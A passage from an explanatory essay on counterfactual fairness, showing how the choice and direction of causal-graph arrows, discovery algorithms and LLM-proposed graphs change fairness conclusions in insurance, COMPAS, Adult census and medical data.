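Cov(E, Y) / Var(E) = (1.25 + 0.5 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 1.1.

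But among people in the same group, an extra point on the test goes with only 1 extra point of outcome. The other 0.1 arises because E is partly a proxy for A. High scorers are more likely to be in group 1, which gets the managers' half-point bonus. In a linear fit, each extra point of score raises the estimated probability of being in group 1 by 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the predicted outcome.

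The definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't rule this out. Under Graph 2 the score is not a descendant of A, so any function of the score passes, including 0.2 + 1.1E, which is slightly more accurate than E + 0.25. (Zhou and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because the hidden cause makes A correlate with the noise in the score.) Under Graph 3, 0.2 + 1.1E also passes, since A influences it only through the permitted path. Anyone who objects to the managers' bonus should still prefer E + 0.25, because the steeper slope gives part of the bonus to people who score like members of group 1.

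Actuaries have studied this problem closely because European law forbids insurers to price by gender. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) expresses the price that ignores the protected attribute as an average of the full model's prices, weighted by the probability of each attribute value given the customer's other features. The proxy effect comes from those weights, so the remedy is to use the same weights for every customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes this as fitting a model with the protected attribute, then averaging its prices over a fixed "pricing distribution". Weights of one half each give E + 0.25 here. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the fixed-weight price equals the one that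 ignores the attribute if the attribute adds no information about claims once the other features are known. In the example, both slopes would be 1 without the managers' bonus.

The proxy effect can be much larger than 0.1 in real prices. The 2025 working paper version of Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, uses data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec and treats a low credit score as the sensitive attribute. If regulation only required insurers to leave out the credit score, most policyholders might get a modest rebate, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15–30% too much. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) finds that leaving race out of the model narrows but does not close the gap in average premiums between racial groups.

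The actuarial method of Lindholm and colleagues doesn't depend on the causal graph, so it gives E + 0.25 under all three graphs. This amounts to permitting the path through the score. They assume that law or social norms have sorted the variables into protected and unprotected ones. In their main example, the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the unprotected variables are known. They regard the price as non-discriminatory whether the correlation between the protected attribute and the unprotected variables is causal or purely statistical. Someone who accepts Graph 1 would say that the insurer has removed the managers' bias but left the schools' bias in.

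The remaining option is to adjust the score. This removes the schools' bias, but it requires each applicant's A at prediction time. It is also the wrong correction if Graph 2 is true, because Ben loses a point for an advantage that did not come from A.

### Is this just demographic parity?

With the cutoff at 1.0, the Graph 1 predictor accepts 40% of each group, while the predictor for Graphs 2 and 3 accepts 23% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Counterfactual fairness therefore gives demographic parity under Graph 1 but not under Graphs 2 and 3, so modellers can't skip the causal graph and just equalise acceptance rates.

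In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They assume that the hidden variables behind a fair predictor, such as "knowledge" in the law school model, are independent of the protected attribute. A counterfactually fair predictor then gives the same distribution of predictions in each group, because changing the attribute doesn't alter the predictions and the hidden variables have the same distribution in every group. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, treat its output as the hidden variable, and use that variable as the prediction, so changing the attribute doesn't alter the prediction.

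Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that neither half holds in general. Parity follows when the predictor uses only noise terms that are independent of A, as under Graph 1. It need not follow when the noise terms are correlated with A, or when the predictor uses variables that come before A. Path-specific versions of the definition, which permit some of the influence of A, have no simple link to parity either. The predictor E + 0.25 is fair but violates parity under Graph 2, where the score correlates with A but does not descend from it, and under Graph 3, where the path is permitted.

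Silva's objection to the converse is more surprising because it applies even under Graph 1. The derivation above assumed that Ana's noise term is 0.6 in both groups. But people who do well under one group's circumstances might do only somewhat well under the other's, so that the two noise terms have a correlation ρ below 1. Nobody ever observes one person's score in both groups, so even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would not reveal ρ. If ρ = 0.5, Ana's noise term in group 1 would average 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Her prediction from 0.75 + (E − A) would then average 1.05 in group 1, compared with 1.35 in group 0. The graph and data are unchanged and the predictor still satisfies parity, but it is no longer counterfactually fair.

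*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* had already shown that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has fixed a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter knew this, and they distinguish their own setting as one where they "can build a causal model of our choice". Silva calls this step a reification, because labelling a predictor's output as a cause of someone's test score doesn't make it one. Silva is right, and the objection is especially strong when the parties disagree about the graph. If a modeller may choose the graph after seeing the predictor, every predictor that satisfies parity counts as fair, regardless of which party is right about the graph.

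The objection doesn't apply to all of Rosenblatt and Witter's paper. They point out that a predictor which fails parity can't be counterfactually fair if its hidden variables are independent of the protected attribute. They rebuilt the two law school predictors and tested whether the predictions had the same median for each combination of race and sex. They found no sign of a difference for the "knowledge" predictor (p = 0.95) but a clear one for the residual predictor (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Kusner and colleagues had said that their additive model implies parity and that data could refute this. The result is evidence against the assumption that the residuals are independent of race and sex, though it doesn't show which arrow or equation is wrong.

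Anthis and Veitch show how the matching group criterion changes with the graph. They assume that A and Y don't affect each other and that no independence results from effects that happen to cancel out, which excludes counterexamples like Silva's. In their three cases, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to

- demographic parity, if A biases the recorded outcome, as when police record one group's crimes more often;
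- equalised odds, meaning equal predictions among people with the same outcome, if A and the outcome both affect who is in the data;
- calibration, meaning equal outcomes among people with the same prediction, if A and the other inputs affect who is in the data.

In a test with simulated biases in the Adult data, the fair predictor's positive rates differed between the groups by only 0.05 percentage points when the bias was in the recorded outcome. With the two kinds of selection, the gaps were 13 and 14 points, although the predictor nearly satisfied the criterion that matched each graph. An auditor who demands demographic parity is therefore implicitly relying on a causal graph.

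Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) draw a more precise connection in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their model, a hidden ability is independent of group, and the counterfactual keeps a person's ability but draws fresh noise. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to parity among people of equal ability. To show why overall parity is too weak, they simulate a feature that rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other. Overall parity treats the highest scorers in both groups alike, whereas counterfactual fairness treats the highest scorers in one group like the lowest scorers in the other.

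Their law school results also depend on how they estimate ability. With Kusner and colleagues' "knowledge" model, a method that enforces only overall parity reduced the fairness violation to about 9% of the ordinary predictor's. When a neural network inferred ability instead, the same method's violation was 16.6 times the ordinary predictor's. Conditional parity still needs a causal model, because somebody has to define ability and specify how the scores reflect it.

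### When the modeller gets an arrow wrong

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, work out what happens when a modeller enforces fairness under a mistaken graph. In their example, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects what car a person buys:

education = race + U + noise, salary = education + noise, car = salary + noise,

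where race is 0 or 1, U is an unobserved factor such as location, and each noise term has variance 1. The modeller wants to predict salary from the other variables with

Ŷ = w₁ × education + w₂ × car + w₃ × race.

Changing race from 0 to 1 raises both education and car by 1, so the prediction changes by w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Suppose the modeller reverses the last arrow, believing that the car affects the salary. In that graph the car is not a descendant of race, so the modeller calculates a change of only w₁ + w₃. The fairness constraint makes that sum zero but doesn't limit w₂.

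If U is independent of race, the most accurate predictor that passes this mistaken test has weights of 4/9 on education, 5/9 on car and −4/9 on race. Changing race actually moves its prediction by 5/9. With no fairness constraint, the best predictor has weights of ½ on education and ½ on car, and changing race moves its prediction by 1. The modeller has therefore removed 4/9 of the influence of race but believes that all of it is gone.

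Ma and colleagues' other example is a missing arrow. Only 10% of the people in the data belong to the minority, so a fitted model might omit the effect of race on education. Education and car then both look like non-descendants of race, and the test checks only whether w₃ is zero. A predictor that equals education passes, although changing race moves it by a full point. This is the same dispute as the one about Ana and Ben, with education in place of the test score. Here the arrow can go missing by accident, most likely for the group with the least data.

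They then propose a method that doesn't need a graph from the modeller, though they concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model. Their method assumes that nothing affects the protected attribute, which rules out Graph 2. It also assumes that variables which directly affect the outcome predict it in the same way in every group. This second assumption fails for Ana and Ben, because group 1 gets higher ratings than group 0 at the same test score.

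A modeller could have caught the reversed arrow. If cars affected salaries and race affected only education, race and cars would be uncorrelated, but in these data they are correlated. To keep the mistaken graph, the modeller would have to add a hidden common cause of race and cars. Ana and Ben can't run such a check because all three of their graphs imply the same distribution of A, E and Y.

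## Can data settle which graph is right?

More records of group, test score and rating would not help Ana and Ben's employer learn which of the three graphs is right. Some other disputes are much easier to settle with data. The university that wanted to predict graduation drew an arrow from race to jobs and another from jobs to study, and a sceptic might reverse the second one. If the university is right, race and study hours are correlated, but not among students with the same job status. If the sceptic is right, race and study hours are uncorrelated in the whole student body but correlated among students with jobs, because having a job is then a collider. An ordinary survey could distinguish the two graphs, provided that no unrecorded factor affects more than one of these variables.

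### Graphs that imply the same independences

If three variables X, M and Y have one arrow between X and M, one between M and Y, and none between X and Y, the two arrows can point in four ways.

| Graph | Shape | X and Y overall | X and Y among cases with the same M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X → M → Y | chain | dependent | independent |
| X ← M ← Y | chain | dependent | independent |
| X ← M → Y | fork | dependent | independent |
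| X → M ← Y | collider | independent | dependent |

Independence tests can distinguish the collider from the two chains and the fork, but they can't distinguish those three from each other. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the chain from smoking to bronchitis to dyspnoea (shortness of breath) as an example. If smoking and bronchitis have a correlation of 0.5, and bronchitis and dyspnoea have one of 0.4, the chain implies a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between smoking and dyspnoea. The reversed chain, in which dyspnoea causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes smoking, implies the same correlation.

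All graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. A partially directed graph represents the class, with an arrow wherever the arrow points the same way in every member and a plain line wherever the direction varies. The chains and the fork therefore become X — M — Y, while the collider keeps both arrows.

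In Ana and Ben's case, every pair of variables is dependent whether or not you hold the third fixed. Six loop-free graphs link all three pairs, and all six are equivalent, so the partially directed graph has no arrows.

A larger sample can't always settle which way an arrow points. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 cases from a graph with six variables and seven arrows. Three standard algorithms recovered every link and the direction of four arrows, but left the other three undirected. More data wouldn't change that, because a graph with some of those three arrows reversed, and with the strengths and noise adjusted, can produce exactly the same distribution.

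### Hidden common causes

If everyone agrees that A comes before the test and the test before the rating, the only one of the six graphs left is the one with the arrows of Graph 1. But this assumes that the data include every common cause. Graph 2, in which a hidden variable produces the correlation between A and the score, fits the same data and the same time order. So does every mixture of the two graphs, in which A causes part of the gap and the hidden variable causes the rest.

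Independence tests can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause, but only with data on another variable that comes before A. Suppose A is race and the employer also knows the race of each applicant's mother. If a hidden factor affected both the applicant's race and the score, the applicant's race would be a collider between that factor and the mother's race, so the mother's race would correlate with the score among applicants of the same race. Finding no correlation would be evidence against the hidden factor. But the mother's race probably relates to the score in other ways, such as through family wealth, so the two would correlate even without a hidden factor and the test would be inconclusive.

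Ignoring hidden causes can make a fair decision look discriminatory. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, imagine two courses in which marks depend on motivation. One professor marks down students of one gender, and the other marks fairly. Among students with the same mark in the unfair course, those of the disadvantaged gender are more motivated, so they do better in the fair one. If nobody recorded motivation and the fair course came later, a modeller who allows no hidden causes has to draw an arrow from gender to the mark in the fair course, because no other graph fits.

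### How discovery algorithms work

Causal discovery algorithms automate this kind of reasoning. The main ones use independence tests, scores, or assumptions about the noise.

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if its two variables are independent, either overall or with some other variables held fixed. It then checks each remaining X — M — Y with no line between X and Y. If X and Y were independent without holding M fixed, M must be a collider, and PC draws both arrows into it. Finally, if pointing a line one way would create a new collider or a loop, PC points it the other way.

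*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) lists three assumptions behind causal graphs:

- The Markov condition: each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its direct causes are held fixed.
- Faithfulness: no independence comes from effects that happen to cancel out.
- Sufficiency: there are no hidden common causes.

FCI (fast causal inference) also uses independence tests but drops the sufficiency assumption. Its output has more kinds of mark, including a double-headed arrow for a hidden common cause and a small circle where the data don't determine the mark at the end of an arrow. Given the time order, FCI would draw A ○→ score for Ana and Ben. This means the score doesn't affect A, but A may affect the score, or they may share a hidden cause, or both.

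GES (greedy equivalence search) gives each graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra parameters. It adds links as long as the score improves, then removes links as long as that improves the score. Equivalent graphs get equal scores, so GES too returns a partially directed graph. BOSS (best order score search) searches over orderings of the variables. For each ordering, it picks the best-scoring set of causes for each variable from the variables earlier in the order. It then moves variables within the ordering to improve the total score. Both methods assume no hidden common causes.

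LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can direct every arrow, because it uses more than independences among the variables. It assumes linear effects, no hidden common causes, and non-normal noise. Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise is also uniform between −1 and 1. Regressing Y on X leaves the noise, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of ½ and a residual of X − Y/2. When Y is 2, X must be 1, so the residual is 0. When Y is 0, the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. The residual therefore depends on Y, which shows that the regression ran in the wrong direction. If X and the noise were both normal, the residual would be independent of the predictor in both regressions. In Binkytė and colleagues' simulation, LiNGAM got the graph wrong when the noise was normal and recovered it fully when the noise was uniform.

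### Why social data cause trouble

Race, sex and most decisions are categories, which don't fit LiNGAM's linear equations. Binkytė and colleagues couldn't use it on either of the two best-known fairness datasets, the Adult census extract and COMPAS (records on criminal defendants in Florida).

Faithfulness fails when an institution exactly offsets a disadvantage. Suppose one racial group has lower test scores and a college gives applicants from that group a bonus that exactly makes up for the difference. Race and admission are then uncorrelated, so the PC algorithm deletes the link between them, even though race affects admission both directly and through the score. In a small sample, PC can also delete the link when the bonus is roughly the right size.

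Selection bias also makes it harder to learn the graph from data. In the COMPAS data, the PC algorithm linked race with sex and with age, but couldn't determine the direction of either link. Race doesn't affect a person's sex, so a more likely explanation is that the data cover only people the police had arrested, and race, sex and age all affect who gets arrested. In their work on fair prediction, Zuo and colleagues assume there is no confounding or selection bias, because discovery algorithms perform poorly with either.

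The algorithms also give different results for the arrows that matter most for fairness. In the COMPAS data, PC and FCI produced an arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and a method designed for detecting discrimination did not, and the estimates of discrimination changed with the graph. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran PC, GES and FCI on the Adult data. PC and GES produced a direct arrow from sex to salary, but GES produced no directed path from race to salary. FCI produced a fully directed path to salary from marital status, but not from sex or race. Binkytė and colleagues had run the same three algorithms on seven variables from that dataset, with a time order, and none produced a direct arrow from sex to income. The result can therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes as well as on the algorithm.

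Comparisons with an expert's graph are not encouraging either. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) worked with a medical expert to draw a 27-link graph for 299 heart failure patients. Ignoring direction, PC and FCI each found 7 of the links, GES found 6 and LiNGAM found 10. Most of the links the algorithms drew were in the expert's graph, so their main fault was leaving links out. The expert's graph is a weak standard, though, because it relies on one person's judgement and some reading, and it contains loops, which none of these algorithms allow.

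Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, write that researchers rarely use existing causal discovery algorithms on biomedical data because the algorithms are unstable and sensitive to statistical errors. The algorithms are unlikely to work better on hiring or lending data.

### What background knowledge adds

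A modeller usually knows something about the order of events. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) sorts variables into tiers, with demographic attributes first, then intermediate variables, then the outcome, and forbids arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. This suits fairness problems because the protected attribute is normally in the earliest tier, and a doctoral thesis, *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge*, finds that knowledge about the earliest tiers adds the most information.

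Knowing the direction of one arrow can also settle the direction of others. If smoking comes before bronchitis, the link between them must be smoking → bronchitis. The other link must then be bronchitis → dyspnoea, because the reverse would make bronchitis a collider, which the data rule out.

Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning*, report that this kind of knowledge makes learned graphs more accurate and improves the fairness assessments that rely on them. In an experiment on the same question, described in their 2024 workshop paper, they used eight known graphs with 5 to 37 variables, five of them standard test cases and three their own. They drew 30 samples at each of three sizes (500, 1,000 and 10,000 cases) and ran PC, LiNGAM and hill-climbing, a simple score-based method. They ran each algorithm with and without the rules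 that nothing affects a sensitive variable and that the target affects nothing. The figures below are numbers of arrows divided by the number in the true graph.

| Method | Correct, without rules | Correct, with rules | Wrong, without rules | Wrong, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hill-climbing | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LiNGAM | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

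The drop in wrong arrows is partly automatic, because the rules ban some of them. The figures for correct arrows are less reliable. Two averages for the results with the rules should match but don't: 0.66 across the three methods and 0.61 in the paper's breakdown by sample size. The paper's text also reports a slight fall for PC, but the table shows a slight rise.

Putting each sensitive variable in the right category matters more for fairness, for example whether it affects the target or its influence is blocked. Cohausz and colleagues found only a modest improvement here. With the rules, hill-climbing identified more than 75% of the variables that affect the target and about 67% of the blocked ones, but only about 35% of those whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other, as in the example of the two courses.

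The rules were also true by construction in this experiment. "Nothing affects race" is a safe rule if race means ancestry, but less safe if it means the race that an official or the person records. A time order also doesn't rule out hidden causes. Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, combine tiers with methods that allow for hidden variables. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) adds tiers to GES, but the output is still a partially directed graph. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, also assume that a modeller usually can't expect to have a single fully directed graph.

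### Trying to refute a graph

Testing a proposed graph is easier than finding one from scratch. If there are no hidden causes, each missing arrow implies an independence that the modeller can check. The university's graph runs from race to jobs to study to graduation, with no other arrows. It implies that race and study are independent among students with the same job status, and that jobs and graduation are independent among students who study equally long. If the data contradict the first independence, the graph is wrong, but the test doesn't show how to repair it, because race may affect study directly or a hidden factor may affect both jobs and study.

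In a large dataset, almost any graph will fail some test by a small margin. One way to judge the failures is to shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and count how many tests each shuffled version fails. If the proposed graph fails as many tests as the shuffled ones, the tests give no reason to prefer its author's placement of the variables to a random one.

Independence tests favour graphs with many arrows. A graph that links every pair of variables implies no independences, so they cannot refute it. All three of Ana and Ben's graphs link every pair.

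Equations and hidden variables can also have testable consequences. Bob's income as an immigrant depended on the form of the income equation. If nationality shifts everyone's income by the same amount, immigrants' incomes are as spread out as locals'. If it changes everyone's income by the same proportion, the standard deviation of immigrants' incomes is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of the locals'. The tax authority could distinguish these two forms by comparing the standard deviations in its data.

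The law school's "knowledge" model is harder to test. It explains three scores by one hidden quantity, and among students of the same race and sex a model like this can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. A fourth score would make it testable. If r₁₂ is the correlation between scores 1 and 2, and so on, a single hidden cause with linear effects implies

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃.

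### What experiments can test

An experiment can establish an arrow without any assumption about hidden causes, because chance decides who gets the treatment. But each experiment covers only the variable that the experimenter controls:

- Correspondence audits, like the one with names on résumés, test the direct arrow from perceived race to a callback, but not the arrows from race to what is on the résumé or to decisions after the callback.
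- Managers could rate identical work under different names. This would test the half-point bonus for group 1, but not whether A affects the test score.
- The university could give randomly chosen students a grant to replace their wages. If they then studied more, that would support the arrow from jobs to study. It would not show that race affects who needs a job.
- A lottery for places at a better-funded school tests the effect of schooling on scores, at least for the families who enter. It doesn't test whether race affects which school a child would otherwise attend.

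Researchers can't randomly assign race or birth sex. Experiments can therefore confirm later links in a causal chain from race to a test score, but the case for the arrows that leave race itself depends on observational data and assumptions.

### Graphs from language models

A modeller can also describe the variables to a large language model and ask it for a causal graph, since these models are trained on a great deal of text about what affects what.

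Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, tested this on artificial data modelled on the Adult dataset. Their true graph had 15 variables and 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. They added noise, wrong labels and a hidden common cause. They scored each method by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are right) with recall (the share of true arrows found).

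Asking a language model about every pair of variables found 81% of the true arrows, but only 33% of the arrows it proposed were right, for an F1 of 0.47. GES also scored 0.47, and PC scored 0.38. Zanna and Sano's method, which used statistical associations and the model's confidence to choose which pairs to ask about, scored 0.59. It proposed only 17 arrows, and 79% of them were right. It was the only method that found both direct arrows without adding a false one from age to income. The simpler ways of asking a language model added that false arrow.

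This result somewhat overstates how well the method works. Zanna and Sano tuned its settings and reported the best-performing configuration, which requires already knowing the true graph. They also based that graph on earlier fairness papers, which a language model may well have been trained on.

A graph can be mostly right and still give the wrong answer about fairness. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini propose three complete graphs from variable descriptions alone, then merge and edit them. On an Alzheimer's disease graph with 19 arrows, this gave an average F1 of 0.69 over five runs, compared with 0.65 and 0.59 for two older ways of asking the model. In the reference graph, sex affects brain volume, which affects a cognitive test score. When they fitted the graph from each run to data,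 12 of the 15 graphs, including all five from the new method, did not lead to the right conclusion about the effect of sex on the score.

Four of those five graphs had no arrows out of sex, so an auditor would have found no effect. The cause was often the editing step, in which the prompt told the model to remove weakly justified arrows. That step improved the graphs on average, but it deleted every arrow out of sex in three of the four runs that still had one. When asked about one pair of variables at a time, the model made the opposite error and invented a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four runs out of five.

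GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so these error rates are probably out of date. But a better model wouldn't necessarily help with a disputed arrow. If experts disagree about whether race affects a test score other than through schooling, the model was trained on both sides' arguments, and its answer summarizes that literature without adding new evidence. A model could still be useful for listing candidate graphs that the parties hadn't thought of.

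### What stays in dispute

Zanna and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about hidden causes, uncertainty about the direction of arrows, and disagreement about whether a path is acceptable. Direction is usually the smallest problem near the protected attribute, because time order settles it. Hidden causes are harder to settle. Experiments on schooling or tutoring could narrow the plausible range for how much of the one-point gap between Ana's group and Ben's comes from A. But Ana and Ben swap places when that amount is 0.6 of a point, so the evidence would have to be precise enough to show whether the true amount is above or below 0.6.

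Data also can't decide whether "sex" in the graph should mean sex at birth or sex at the time of applying.

Graphs 1 and 3 differ only in a value judgement, so they imply the same result for every possible dataset and experiment. Someone who permits the path through the test score can accept every finding about how A affects scores and still rank Ben above Ana.

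## How much do fairness findings move in real datasets?

Ana and Ben swapped places when one arrow in the causal graph changed, but their numbers were invented. Several researchers have tested how much the graph matters in practice by recalculating the same fairness measures on one dataset under different graphs. Most of them measure how much a protected attribute affects an outcome in the data, such as reoffending or income.

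### When a mediator becomes a confounder

Binkytė and colleagues start with a very small change. A protected attribute A and a third variable C both affect an outcome Y, and the only dispute is which way the arrow between A and C points. If A affects C, then C is a mediator, and

total effect = P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

indirect effect = Σ P(y | a₀, c) × [P(c | a₁) − P(c | a₀)],

where a₁ and a₀ are the two groups and the sum runs over the values c of C. The total effect is then the raw gap between the groups. If C affects A, then C is a confounder, and

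total effect = Σ [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] × P(c)

indirect effect = 0.

Suppose A is race, C is age and Y is reoffending, and the two racial groups are equally large. In group 1, 60% of people are young, and in group 0, 40% are. In group 1, 50% of young people and 30% of older people reoffend, compared with 40% and 20% in group 0. The overall reoffending rates are therefore 42% and 28%, a raw gap of 14 points. If age is a mediator, the total effect of race is 14 points, of which 4 go through age. If age is a confounder, the total effect is 10 points, and none of it goes through age.

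The direct effect is 10 points in both cases only because the gap is the same at every age. In general it can differ, because a mediator's values should be weighted by how common they are in group 0, and a confounder's by how common they are overall. Binkytė and colleagues print the overall weights for both graphs, which looks like a slip. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives the right formula for a mediator.

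### Race and reoffending in Florida

Binkytė and colleagues then applied four discovery algorithms to five variables from the COMPAS data: race, sex, age, prior offences and reoffending within two years. PC and GES left some of the links between race, age and sex undirected, so the researchers estimated the effects for every permissible way of directing them.

The total effect of race ranged from 5.0 to 12.5 points, always to the disadvantage of non-white defendants. The 12.5-point figure is the raw gap, which equals the total effect if neither age nor sex is a confounder. The 5.0-point figure comes from the FCI graph, in which both are confounders.

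Indirect discrimination moved much more. Binkytė and colleagues use this term for influence through variables they consider illegitimate, here age and sex. They count influence through prior offences, which they call an "explaining" variable, as legitimate. The table gives indirect discrimination in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants.

| Race and age | Race and sex | PC graph | GES graph |
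| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| race → age | race → sex | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| age → race | race → sex | −6.4 | 0 |
| race → age | sex → race | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Reversing the arrow between race and age in the PC graph changes the finding from discrimination against non-white defendants to discrimination in their favour. In the FCI graph and the fourth algorithm's graph, indirect discrimination is zero because no path runs through age or sex alone. The algorithms also disagree about whether there is a direct arrow from race to reoffending, which makes the findings vary further.

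The reversal is less alarming than it looks, because nobody in a real dispute thinks that age changes a person's race. In practice, the arrow's direction determines whether the auditor compares defendants of the same age. That comparison would be wrong if police arrest people of one race at younger ages and the auditor objects to this. If the link between race and age comes from who gets arrested, neither direction is right, and the true effect may lie outside the range of 5.0 to 12.5.

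The −6.4 estimate is also hard to believe. If age is a confounder, the only illegitimate path left runs through sex. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, fitted a regression to COMPAS data. In that regression, among defendants aged 25 to 45, Black men reoffend about 15 points more often than Black women, and white men about 1 point more often than white women. Even with a 15-point difference, the share of men would have to differ by about 43 points between the two racial groups to produce an effect of 6.4. So the estimate probably includes something other than the path through sex.

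Labelling paths as legitimate or illegitimate matters as much as deciding which arrows the graph contains. Someone who thinks prior offences partly reflect where police patrol would count the path through them as illegitimate, and would therefore treat most of what Binkytė and colleagues call explained as discrimination. Binkytė and colleagues count a path as legitimate if it contains even one explaining variable, so race → sex → priors → reoffending is legitimate under their rule. Under Chiappa and Gillam's approach, the same path would be illegitimate if the arrow from race to sex were objectionable.

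Xiong and Gao found more stable results in the same data. They simulated defendants from each of four causal graphs, redrew one attribute, and measured how much of the variation in reoffending this accounted for. One graph had prior offences and charge severity as mediators, and the other three left out one or both.

| Attribute | Both mediators | No charge severity | No priors | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
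| Age | 12.8% | 13.2% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Race | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Sex | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Age comes first, race second and sex third every time. But this is an easy test, because leaving out a mediator mostly turns an indirect path into a direct one, which shouldn't change an attribute's total effect much. Xiong and Gao never reversed an arrow or let age affect race. Their choice of statistical model affected the results far more than their choice of graph. When they kept the first graph but replaced a flexible model with a linear one, the figure for race fell from 5.0% to 0.4%.

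### Sex and income in the census data

In the Adult census extract, the total effect of sex on income can stay about the same while the conclusion about fairness changes. Binkytė and colleagues used seven variables and treated age and marital status as illegitimate routes from sex to income, and education as a legitimate one. The total effect disadvantaged women by 15.7 points if age is a confounder and by 19.6 if it is a mediator.

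Across the PC and FCI graphs, indirect discrimination ranged from −0.3 to 18.4 points. The top figure requires an arrow from sex to age, which is as odd as one from race to age. If we rule that arrow out and keep only graphs in which age is a confounder, the effect of sex in the PC and FCI graphs consists of −0.3 illegitimate points and 13.2 legitimate ones. In the GES graph, 11.9 points are illegitimate and none are legitimate. The total is 12 or 13 points either way, but an auditor using the PC or FCI graphs would report almost no indirect discrimination, while an auditor using the GES graph would report that almost all of the effect is indirect discrimination.

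The PC and FCI graphs have paths from sex to income through education, including one that continues through marital status. The GES graph has only the path from sex through marital status to income. Any path that includes education counts as legitimate, so whether a graph includes the disputed arrow from sex to education changes whether most of the effect counts as legitimate.

*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), an early paper on path-specific effects, reached yet another result with this dataset. Its graph included both a direct arrow from sex to income and paths through marital status. The paper concluded that there was significant indirect discrimination against women but no direct discrimination, because the direct effect was below the 5-point threshold it used.

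Berarducci and colleagues analysed a revised version of the data twice to demonstrate software that calculates these effects and has a language model write them up. In the first analysis, they treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. In the second, they dropped education, treated family relationship and native country as confounders, and added occupation as a mediator. The table lists these results in percentage points to women's disadvantage.

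| Analysis | Direct effect | Through other variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* | 2.5 | 17.5 through marital status |
| Binkytė and colleagues, PC or FCI, age a confounder | 0 | −0.3 illegitimate, 13.2 legitimate |
| Binkytė and colleagues, GES, age a confounder | 0 | 11.9 illegitimate |
| Berarducci and colleagues, education a confounder | about 16 | up to about 3 |
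| Berarducci and colleagues, relationship a confounder | −0.5 | 1.0 |

These analyses use different columns and estimation methods, so the graph isn't responsible for all of the variation. The last row is also unreliable. Berarducci and colleagues took it to show "no substantial discrimination", with a total effect of only 0.5 points out of a raw gap of 17. But in the Adult data, "relationship" has values such as husband and wife, and hardly any women are husbands. Adjusting for it means comparing male husbands with female husbands. Where the data has no such cases, the software's smoothing rule sets the probability of a low income to one half. The near-zero effect is probably largely due to that rule.

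The zeros in the direct column appear because those graphs have no direct arrow, so they aren't estimates in the ordinary sense either. Zanna and colleagues recommend that auditors distinguish between a path missing from a learned graph and one whose direction the algorithm couldn't resolve, and treat neither as proof that the attribute has no effect.

### A small medical dataset

Nagesh and colleagues also estimated the effect of gender on death among their 299 heart failure patients, using the expert's graph and then the one FCI produced.

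| Effect of gender on death | Expert's graph | FCI graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | −6.88% | +3.17% |
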